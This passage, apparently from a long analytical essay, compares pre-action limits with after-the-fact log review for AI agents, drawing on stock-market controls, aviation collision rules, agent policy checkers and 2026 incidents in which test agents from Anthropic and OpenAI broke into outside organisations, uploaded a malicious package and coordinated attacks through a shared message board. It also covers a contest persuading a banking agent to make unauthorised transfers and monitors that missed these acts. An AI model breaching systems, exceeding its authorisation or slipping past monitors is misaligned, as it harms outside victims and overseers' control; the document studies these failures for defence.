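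In theory, limits enforced by software avoid the worst problems of reviewing logs afterwards and requiring approval beforehand. A limit takes effect before the harm does, and software applies it as strictly to the thousandth request as to the first. But somebody has to know in advance which actions will be harmful, and describe them well enough for software to recognise them. American stockbrokers have had to use limits like these since 2011, and some of them used them badly.

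### Checks on every stock order

Some brokers used to let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifier without routing them through the broker's own systems. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them. The industry called this arrangement "naked access" when nobody checked the orders beforehand. The SEC (2010) ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

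Every broker with direct access to an exchange must now have controls that stop certain orders before they reach it. Some controls cap the financial exposure of a customer or the broker itself. Suppose a broker allows a hedge fund $10 million of exposure, and the fund's positions and open orders already come to $9.8 million. The broker's software would reject an order for 10,000 shares at $30, because it would add $300,000. Other controls catch mistakes. If a share trades at $20 and someone offers to sell at $2, the software rejects the order as a probable typing error. The broker must also block orders that break legal restrictions, such as a ban on a customer trading a particular share.

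The SEC used an example to explain why these tests have to run before a trade. A faulty program might send 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, it would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The agency therefore judged controls that operate only after the trade "inadequate to effectively address the risks".

The rule still leaves work for people. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control the limits itself, so it can't rely on a customer's assurance that someone has checked the orders. Its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. These measures don't catch spoofing, in which each order looks valid on its own, so regulators also need the audit trail of orders.

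### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American broker, was the first company that the SEC punished under the rule. The SEC (2013) traced its failure to two mistakes. In 2005, Knight moved a section of code in its order router, the program that sends orders to the markets, and broke a function that it no longer intended to use but had left in place. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in the same router incorrectly, and certain customer orders then set off the broken function. The router could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

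On August 1, in the first 45 minutes of trading, the router sent more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares, took on several billion dollars in unwanted positions, and eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each of those 45 minutes.

Knight had automated controls on its overall financial exposure but had not linked them to the account that received these trades, so the account could grow without stopping the router. Knight also had no adequate check on orders just before they left for the market. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed a ratio of thousands to one almost immediately.

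Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Nobody acted on them that day. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, which partly excuses the staff, but they arrived in time to prevent the whole loss. When the firm had reviewed its controls, it had largely listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

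Supporters of fixed limits can fairly say that a working limit would have stopped the router within seconds, and that no human approver could have kept up with it. But Knight had no working limit, even though a rule had required one for a year and the firm had strong financial reasons to protect itself. A shop using an AI agent could easily make the same mistake by capping the tool that issues refunds and forgetting the one that issues vouchers.

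A limit in the right place can also fail because it is set too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a cap of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so an order for 60 times the daily volume would have passed. For some trading strategies, Merrill had set caps as high as 25 million shares, which it cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. Between late 2012 and mid-2014, erroneous orders from the firm disrupted the market at least 15 times. Two stocks fell by 99% and recovered within seconds. Merrill paid $12.5 million, also without admitting or denying the findings.

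It is more useful to ask how often a limit blocks anything, and how large a mistake would still get through, than to ask only whether the limit exists. Merrill would have passed an inspection that checked only whether it limited the size of orders.

### Kill switches and trading halts

European rules are more detailed. Since January 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to cap the value and size of each order, reject prices too far from the market, and limit how many messages they send to an exchange. They must also count how often a trading strategy repeats. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This requirement is clearly aimed at faults like Knight's, in which a router repeats the same step without end. It also requires little human approval, since the employee decides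 only whether to restart the strategy and doesn't approve individual orders.

The same regulation requires a kill switch, which can cancel all of a firm's waiting orders at once, on every exchange if necessary. Staff must monitor trading live, with alerts within five seconds of the event. A kill switch prevents less than a limit does because someone has to decide to use it. Five minutes of hesitation by Knight's staff would have cost about $50 million at the average rate. Cancelling orders also doesn't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have held whatever it had bought by then.

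Exchanges can stop trading altogether. In the United States, if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% before that time triggers another pause, and a fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, without anyone having to decide whether the panic was justified.

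The earlier market-wide halt failed in the crash of May 6, 2010, because prices didn't fall far enough to trigger it. A much smaller safeguard did work. Software at the exchange that traded S&P 500 futures paused trading for five seconds, and the joint SEC and CFTC staff report found that prices then stabilised and soon began to recover. Regulators later lowered the market-wide thresholds to the current percentages and added price bands for individual shares. Supporters want people to use records of AI agents' actions in the same way, as evidence for setting better limits.

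Some products for AI agents already include a kill switch. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a layer of software between agents and their tools that can terminate an agent for breaking the rules. It also gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls after violations and can recover with good behaviour. A market-wide halt would be harder to copy for agents, because share orders go through a limited number of exchanges and trading systems, whereas agents reach banks, shops and mail servers by many separate routes.

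### A machine that outranks the controller

Aviation rules specify in advance whether pilots should follow a machine or a person when their instructions conflict. Airliners carry equipment that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon the planes will pass each other. About 15 to 35 seconds before a dangerously close pass, depending on altitude, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Under international rules, pilots must obey even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft.

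On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. A controller had told the airliner's crew to descend. Seconds later, their onboard collision-avoidance system signaled them to climb, but they kept descending. The cargo jet's crew followed their own system's signal to descend. Either the controller's instructions or the systems' signals could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same source. In 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to make clear that crews should follow the system when it conflicts with the controller.

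This works partly because the task is narrow. The equipment measures the distance between two aircraft directly and coordinates both crews. A controller looking at a radar picture several seconds old may not manage that in time. But the equipment has a fixed blind spot near the ground, where the collision near Washington happened.

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, has an automatic check that should never approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address, even at the user's request. The user can still turn the check off or run the command by hand. This leaves the final decision with a person but prevents them from allowing the action by absent-mindedly clicking "approve".

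### One refund request, step by step

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes the Open Agent Passport, a standard way to apply fixed limits to AI agents. The passport is a signed file that identifies an agent and lists what it may do and up to what amounts. Software checks each tool call the agent requests against the passport before the tool runs. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops and operates the version tested, so all the results below come from the vendor.

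Uchibeke writes the check as a function:

*authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)*

*T* is the tool call, *P* the passport and *Π* the written policy for that kind of action. The function returns a decision *D* (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and a signed log entry *L*. It doesn't use an AI model, so the same request under the same policy always gets the same decision.

Suppose the online shop gives its agent a passport with a limit of $200 per refund. The agent requests a refund of $450, and later another of $45.

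| Test, in order | $450 request | $45 request |
|---|---|---|
| Is the passport active? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it list refunds among the permitted actions? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a policy for refunds exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the agent's identity verified to the level that the policy demands? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the amount above the limit? | Yes, so deny | No |
| Is the currency outside the permitted list? | | No |
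| Is the stated reason outside the permitted list? | | No |
| Does the passport require a person's approval? | | No, so allow |

A "no" in any of the first four rows also leads to a refusal. If the checking service fails, the software refuses by default unless an operator changes this setting. The last row was unfinished when Uchibeke published. The specification provides for sending a request to a person, but APort's version couldn't do this yet, so companies that wanted human approval had to build it themselves.

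None of the tests checks how much the customer is owed, so a refund of $180 on a $45 order passes. A rule comparing the refund with the order's price would catch this, but under the specification, rules can use only information in the request, the passport and the policy. The agent would have to supply the price, and it might supply the wrong order's price. The restriction makes the check fast and predictable, but it also leaves the software relying on whatever the agent reports.

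In a test of 1,000 requests, the check took a median of 53 milliseconds, including about 20 to fetch the passport, 15 to apply the policy and 10 to sign the decision. This excludes the time a request takes to travel to APort's servers and back. A version running on the user's own machine took 174 milliseconds, mainly because of how it started its Python program. A customer waiting for a refund would not notice either delay.

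APort also ran a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed payments to anyone and set high limits, attackers succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). In 202 attempts the model never requested a transfer, so its own training stopped roughly a quarter of the attacks. The policy software denied only five requests. At the hardest level, with a strict policy and a $5,000 prize, none of 879 attempts succeeded. In several sessions people convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the software blocked it.

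The contest supports the narrow but important claim that persuading the model doesn't change the limit. It provides little evidence of how safe a useful agent would be. Uchibeke describes the strict policy in one place as "zero capabilities, $0 limit", and an agent barred from all transfers will not make a bad one. Elsewhere Uchibeke writes that the policy permitted transfers to approved recipients, which is hard to reconcile with the first description. A better test would let the agent make ordinary payments, then count the fraudulent ones that got through and the honest ones that the software refused. The participants also chose their own level, so the two groups of attackers may have differed.

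Uchibeke acknowledges several things the software can't do. It doesn't prevent a permitted action from having unintended effects, and it doesn't judge the content of a message. It is useless if an attacker controls the program that runs the agent, because that program can skip the check. It has no rules yet for an agent that hands part of its task to another agent. Version 1.0 checks each tool call separately, so it would miss the split refund. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

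### Suspicious patterns and data with labels

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall of the same name that relies more on known signs of attack than on limits set by the operator. The firewall extracts all the text from a tool call, including text deep inside nested data, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks. It then applies the operator's policies. Calls that look risky wait for a person, who has five minutes to respond.

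Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test that its developers put together from published techniques. The test shows that Aegis's patterns match the attacks they were written for, but a new kind of attack might match none of them, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Aegis also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries containing "or", such as a search for orders that are late or damaged, because attackers often add an "or" condition to make a database reveal too much. Nian and colleagues cite the same results as evidence that checking every action is practical, but two of them also worked on Aegis, so this isn't independent confirmation.

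Even a false alarm rate of 1.2% would give the company in the staffing example, whose agents take 50 actions a minute, 864 false alarms a day. If each took 30 seconds to resolve, the total would be more than seven hours of work. That is far less work than approving every action, but the people doing it might soon expect every alarm to be false.

Other researchers want rules that take account of what an agent did earlier. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) labels data and keeps the labels attached as the agent works. In one example, an agent is about to send an email outside the organisation that draws on an untrusted source and contains something secret. Either might be acceptable alone, but the policy forbids the combination, so the software blocks the email. This addresses the problem of steps that look harmless one at a time. According to Uchibeke, an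 earlier version raised agents' compliance with policies from 48% to 93%.

Rules of this kind can easily forbid too much. The shop's refund agent reads emails from strangers, which are untrusted, looks up customers' addresses, which are private, and replies by email. A simple version of the rule would block every reply, so the shop would need a correctly written exception for sending customers their own details.

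Rules fixed in advance also need a default for cases that nobody anticipated. *Tether* (2026), a policy language for agents, requires each policy to state whether the software allows or denies an action that no rule covers. Denying by default is safer, but the agent will keep stopping until someone has listed everything it legitimately needs. If the default is to allow, the rules protect only against dangers that someone foresaw. *Tether* is written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove that software meets its specification. Such a proof can rule out errors in applying a policy, but the policy itself may still be badly designed.

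### When an AI model applies the limits

Many limits are hard to write as a formula. "Don't delete other people's work" is clear to a colleague, but a program would need a record of whose work each file is. Some companies therefore have a second AI model check each action against rules written in ordinary language. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which became the default for most subscribers in August 2026.

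According to Anthropic, auto mode lets some actions through without asking the second model, including reading files and editing those within the user's own project. For everything else, the second model first makes a quick decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reasons through the case more carefully and decides again. It sees the user's messages and the agent's requests but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

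Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from its study of paid testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so using both would have raised the total to just 89.6%. But the commands in the study were clearly dangerous.

Real cases are less obvious. Auto mode let through about nine (17%) of the 52 actions Anthropic collected in which Claude had gone beyond what its users wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, asking Claude to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

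Two groups of university researchers then tried deliberately vague requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a system where other people had jobs with similar names. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks with newer models. They also resubmitted the recorded actions to the checking model with an added sentence stating what the user permitted, such as deleting only files belonging to a certain person and project.

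| Test of auto mode | Harmful or unauthorised actions let through | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real work by its staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, same actions resubmitted unchanged | 67% of 24 | 42% of 52 |
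| Yang and colleagues, same actions with the limits spelled out | 8% of 24 | 2% of 52 |

The tests by Ji and colleagues show that auto mode's error rate depends greatly on how clearly the user has expressed the limits. They made the task hard by putting forbidden targets right next to permitted ones, so they warn against comparing their result with Anthropic's 17%. For the same reason, the result does not mean that auto mode fails four times out of five in daily use.

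In Ji and colleagues' test, more than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the checking model. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the file that listed the items. Auto mode allows such edits without a check because programmers can normally restore an earlier version, but here the file controlled a running system. The agent used the tool it had and wasn't trying to evade the check. As at Knight, the safeguard didn't cover the route the action took.

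Yang and colleagues' results are the best evidence for writing limits down. Of 143 actions that went too far, across auto mode and two rival products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The checking model could not have enforced those rules because nobody had supplied them. More capable models didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, misses fell from ten to one, but only because it returned no verdict in the difficult cases, which the software treats as a block. The number of harmless actions blocked also rose, from 23 to 134 out of 224.

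When the researchers spelled out the limits and reran the tasks from the start, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. An agent that knows the limits may therefore need a checker less. But the researchers took these limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while real users would leave things out. In the experiment on agent overreach in the previous section, people who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer unwanted actions than people who decided case by case.

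Even with clear limits, a model may allow a violation because it rates the violation as minor. OpenAI's Codex rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. It approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly because it judged them small or reversible. A model's judgments can also vary between runs. Over three rounds of judging the same 24 forbidden actions, auto mode let through 13, then 10, then 16. A $200 limit enforced by software produces the same result every time, which makes it much easier to test and to explain to a customer.

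For now, a model that checks actions seems a reasonable replacement for a tired person clicking "approve". Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may have other causes, but it is consistent with the experiment. A model is a poor replacement for a hard limit, though, when a hard limit is enough. If a refund must never exceed $200, a program can compare two numbers, and a customer's email can't change the result, however persuasive it is.

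### Choosing the numbers

Somebody still has to set the $200 limit, and the log is the best place to start. A program that checks every action can also record each request, including those it blocks, along with the rule it applied and the outcome. The operator can then test a new limit on old requests, or run it for a while in an "observe" mode like the one in Shaw's system.

Suppose the shop's log for one month contains 10,000 correct refunds and 100 wrong ones. A limit of $200 would have stopped 40 of the wrong refunds and 300 correct ones. Lowering it to $100 would have stopped another 20 wrong refunds and another 1,200 correct ones. If the software refuses everything above the limit, the lower limit would block 60 more correct refunds for each additional wrong one it stops, which few shops would accept.

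If the software passes those refunds to an employee instead, the lower limit looks better. At 25 cents a check, reviewing the extra 1,220 refunds costs $305. If the 20 wrong ones average $150 and the employee catches 60% of them, the shop saves $1,800. The right limit therefore depends on what happens to the requests that exceed it, and it can be much stricter if a person quickly decides on them than if the software simply refuses them.

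The log contains only what has already happened, so operators can't use it to set every threshold. Knight's log on July 31, 2012 would have shown no need for a check on runaway orders. For rare disasters, the operator has to ask how much damage an agent could do if it malfunctioned completely, and set the limit by what the company could survive. An agent that normally issues $3,000 of refunds a day might have a daily cap of $10,000, even if it has never come close to that amount.

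The people who set the limits may also prefer them loose. A blocked order or refund costs money and annoys a customer immediately, while the disaster the limit is meant to prevent may never happen. Lek Securities relaxed its controls after a profitable customer complained, and Merrill tightened its highest limits only once the SEC was investigating. Companies that run AI agents face the same temptation, and in most cases no regulator examines the limits they choose.

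## Whether review can catch up with the harm

If a limit is too loose or missing, a harmful action goes through and the operator has only the log to rely on. The harm that then builds up depends on how fast the agent works, how often it goes wrong and how long the review is delayed.

### A model of the delay

Suppose a company's agents take *r* actions a minute, a share *s* of those actions is harmful, and the review delay is *d* minutes. The number of harmful acts completed before review is

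*N = r × s × d*

The agents in the staffing example took 50 actions a minute. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and the delay is 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, *N* is 50 × 0.001 × 1,440 = 72. With a delay of five minutes, *N* is 0.25. This is an average, with at least one harmful action waiting for review a little over a fifth of the time.

Faster review can prevent harmful acts when the errors share a cause. If they all come from the mislabelled column in the shop's database, for example, a reviewer who finds the first can stop the rest, so a shorter delay prevents most of the damage. If the errors are unrelated, the agents will make 72 a day however quickly someone reads the log. A faster reviewer then only finds each error sooner, which helps if there is still time to undo it.

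If *u* is the share of harmful acts that someone can undo, the permanent damage is *N × (1 − u)*. With *u* at 90%, the 24-hour delay leaves about seven permanent harms out of 72. A longer delay lets more harmful acts happen and also lowers *u*. For example, a company that keeps backups for 30 days can restore a deleted file after a week but not after three months.

The average in this model can badly mislead an operator. Two companies might both average 1 harmful action in 1,000. At the first, mistakes come at random, while at the second the agents work perfectly for 999 days and then a faulty update makes every action wrong on the thousandth. With a 24-hour delay, the first company always has about 72 undiscovered mistakes, but the second has none for almost three years and then 72,000 at once. A five-minute delay would cut that to 250, which is still a thousand times the average of 0.25.

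This is a correlated fault, in which one cause makes many actions wrong at once. AI agents are prone to it because many copies run on the same model with the same tools and instructions. The second company's log would have shown no warning sign for 999 days. An operator can estimate the worst case by setting *s* to 1 and asking whether the company could survive *r × d* wrong actions. Knight Capital, whose router went wrong on almost every order, barely survived.

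### The Claude incidents

Anthropic tests how well its models can break into computers before releasing them. In a typical exercise, Claude gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret text from another machine. An outside company, Irregular, built some of these exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. In a few runs, Claude broke into real organisations' systems over the internet.

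Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The dates below come from two 2026 Anthropic papers, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
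| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic later finds in July |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic sends notice to Irregular and the three organisations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
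| August | Anthropic discovers the January incident |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident |

In the April incident, the delay was between twelve and sixteen weeks, but searching the records took only about a day. With the help of an AI agent, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. A person spending an hour on each run would have needed about 70 years of full-time work.

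The rest of the delay occurred because nobody was looking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Sampling catches common errors but often misses rare ones. The four incidents involved seven runs. A random sample of 10% of all runs would have had a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven, and a 1% sample would have had a 7% chance. Even then, the reviewer would have had to recognise what the transcript showed.

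A monitor could have caught the agents while they were still running. Each of the seven runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of work, so hourly checks would have given many chances to interrupt. The January run also contained an obvious warning. When the model found that its assigned target was unavailable, it tried to abort the task, and it tried seven more times later. The attempts failed, and no one read the transcript for more than six months.

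One incident did move too fast for hourly checks. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. The package was public for just under an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. In that time, 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it, roughly one every four minutes. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into that company's systems. A reviewer with a five-minute delay might have limited the damage to one or two systems. A reviewer who arrived after an hour would have been too late to save any of the 15, but might still have had time to protect the rest of the security company.

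The delay was longer for the victims than for Anthropic. Three days after finding the incidents, the company sent notices but could reach only two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything. One organisation had lost control of account credentials and several hundred rows of real data, and it could not start changing passwords until it knew. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event.

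### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's July review missed the January incident because its search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Reading the 141,006 records in the July review more carefully would not have uncovered the incident.

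Anthropic then searched a much broader set of about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This result is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A scan that misses half of all such incidents would have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan, so a new kind of incident might be harder to find. A harmful act that left no trace of internet access would not have reached the second stage.

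Only six of the 141,006 runs in the July review were harmful, but the share depended heavily on the situation. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the simulation software actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, an operator who had measured the share of harmful runs on ordinary tasks would not have been prepared for a task that couldn't be solved within the permitted targets.

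Almost everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which has already changed its account of why the models acted as they did. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access to the transcripts and to staff. METR had published no findings from that investigation by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, is a separate and more limited review for METR, based only on the company's risk report.

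Other organisations have published less about how they search their records. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. Google confirmed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had written about it. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping it quiet for months. A company's silence can add to the delay caused by review, and other laboratories that use the same tester then lose the chance to check their records sooner. METR (2026) ran an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported on August 31 that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the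 most serious ones.

### OpenAI's alarms

People at OpenAI noticed the problem several times before it reached Hugging Face. The company's agents had access to a shared internal store of software packages, and some of them turned it into the message board described earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that its agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

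After an outage on July 4, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took the store offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Between July 11 and 13, two weeks after the first alert, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not understand the significance of the message board. The team that had seen the board in May evidently hadn't made its significance clear to them. Like the FAA with its radar data, OpenAI had the information but nobody whose job was to put it together. In terms of the model, none of these discoveries ended the review delay.

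The next alert came on July 19 and concerned activity against OpenAI's own systems. Nothing the agents did to Hugging Face had set off an alarm at OpenAI. The company connected its agents with the break-in on July 20, nine days after it had begun.

Hugging Face did better, detecting the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It published an account on July 16, at most five days after the break-in began. Lowenstein Sandler is therefore wrong to say that the victims in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases failed to notice the intrusions. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

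The incident is also a real example of a correlated fault. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined it for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, during six days at OpenAI's offices. Early on July 11, one agent posted a promising way in. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing, and by the afternoon most of the agents on the board were taking part. Of the 533 agents active on the board in this period, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. An estimate of the harmful share based on the previous day's attacks on Hugging Face would have been far off. The agents had the same kind of task, often an impossible one, and they persuaded each other, so a fault in one spread to the rest.

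OpenAI has since extended software that reads agents' reasoning and actions during tests and training. OpenAI says that if this had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test, which the staff on call had decided not to do on June 27.

For this reason, OpenAI's new rule for responding may matter more than the new software. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software detects something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, the test continued when there was doubt.

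Even if everyone meets both targets, an agent may keep working for an hour after the software notices a problem. At 50 actions a minute, it would take 3,000 actions in that time. On average three of them would be harmful, or all 3,000 in a correlated fault. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which a person answering a pager at night cannot do.

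### Live blocking compared with offline review

Anthropic later tested which of its safeguards would have caught the first three Claude incidents. Some of these safeguards are automated checks that run beforehand. Another, which Anthropic calls offline monitoring, reads the stored transcript afterwards.

Anthropic's newest live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the company had built them after the incidents to detect exactly this. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would also have blocked all three incidents, but they reacted to the instructions for the exercise, before Claude had done anything. They also flagged more than 40% of the steps that followed, including many before Claude reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these filters in cybersecurity tests because they would block the exercise.

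A more useful comparison is between the offline monitor and auto mode, the live check that Anthropic built for everyday programming.

| Model in the incident | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked | Would the offline monitor have caught the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes |

The two methods failed on different incidents, which is a good reason to run both. The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 because it classified the systems under attack as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning. Auto mode let through most of what the internal research model did, possibly because auto mode's instructions allow normal hacking exercises and this run looked like one.

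Blocking an action mid-run can also change what the model does next. In limited tests, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after auto mode intervened, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Because repeated refusals bring in the user, Anthropic thinks the attack probably could not have continued without a person knowing.

An alarm from the offline monitor can't have this effect once the run is over. The monitor would have caught the internal research model only because the model recorded that it had done harm, and by then the break-in had happened. Even a flawless nightly offline review of the PyPI incident would usually have come too late for all 15 systems.

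Three incidents are too few to give a general catch rate for either method, and Anthropic was testing its own products and already knew the answers. But both companies have concluded that risky actions should be checked before they run. Anthropic's tests now use software that blocks an attempt to escape before the tool call executes, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI found that its live check, which reviews risky tool calls in its programming agent before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Both companies still review actions afterwards as well. Anthropic has extended its offline monitoring to most of its internal use of agents, where blocking every doubtful action would interrupt much ordinary work.

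### What AI reviewers change

Supporters of after-the-fact review can reply that AI models will soon do nearly all the reading and the delay will shrink to minutes. The events of 2026 support much of this. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in about a day. The later scan covered 481 million transcripts, which would have taken one person about 4,000 working years at one minute each. The volume of a log is no longer a good reason to leave most of it unread.

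Speed does little for the cases that a reviewer misses, though. Suppose the reviewer catches a share *c* of harmful acts after a delay *d₁*, and the rest come to light only after a much longer delay *d₂*, perhaps when a victim complains. The average number of undiscovered harmful acts is then

*N = r × s × [c × d₁ + (1 − c) × d₂]*

The company with 50 actions a minute takes 72 harmful ones a day. The results below assume that missed harmful actions take 90 days to surface, about as long as the April incident took.

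| When the reviewer reads the log | Share of harmful acts missed | Undiscovered harmful acts at any time |
|---|---|---|
| The next day | None | 72 |
| The next day | 10% | 713 |
| Within five minutes | 10% | 648 |
| The next day | 5% | 392 |

Cutting the review delay from a day to five minutes removes 65 undiscovered acts, while halving the share of missed cases removes 320, even if the reviewer still takes a day. A company that spends its whole budget on faster review may therefore do better to spend some of it on accuracy, at least when its harmful acts are scattered mistakes. Speed matters most for a correlated fault, in which every action is wrong, because even a mediocre reviewer will catch one of the first few.

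AI reviewers can miss cases because they never see the relevant records, as in the January incident, or because the agent's account misleads them. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also miss the same things. Even a correct warning may have no effect if a person makes the final decision. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some accurate warnings about faulty training exercises as false alarms, so those exercises stayed in use longer. OpenAI's staff had the right explanation in June but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

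Operators can plant known errors in the log to measure what share of cases review misses, much as the shop could plant a fake refund in its approval queue. They should plant some in records that nobody expects to matter, since Anthropic's first search failed because it left records out.

Some harm is also complete within seconds. If the shop's agent emails a stranger's home address to a customer, a reviewer who spots it five minutes later can only prevent a repeat. An AI reviewer can stop the first email only by reading it before it goes out. The review then becomes an automated pre-check, and each false alarm delays a customer who did nothing wrong.

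## Whether the record can be trusted and what it can prove

Reading a log quickly helps little if the log lacks the facts a reviewer needs or if someone has changed them. In the earlier example of an agent's email that gave away confidential details, the log may show the recipient and the time, but not whether anyone approved the email or whether the log entry has been altered.

### What a log has to contain

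Nian and colleagues set out five conditions a log must meet before a reviewer can reach a verdict that would withstand challenge. The table applies them to the email.

| Condition | What a reviewer must be able to find | How the email's log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it | It lists a search of the customer database, but not the query or the results |
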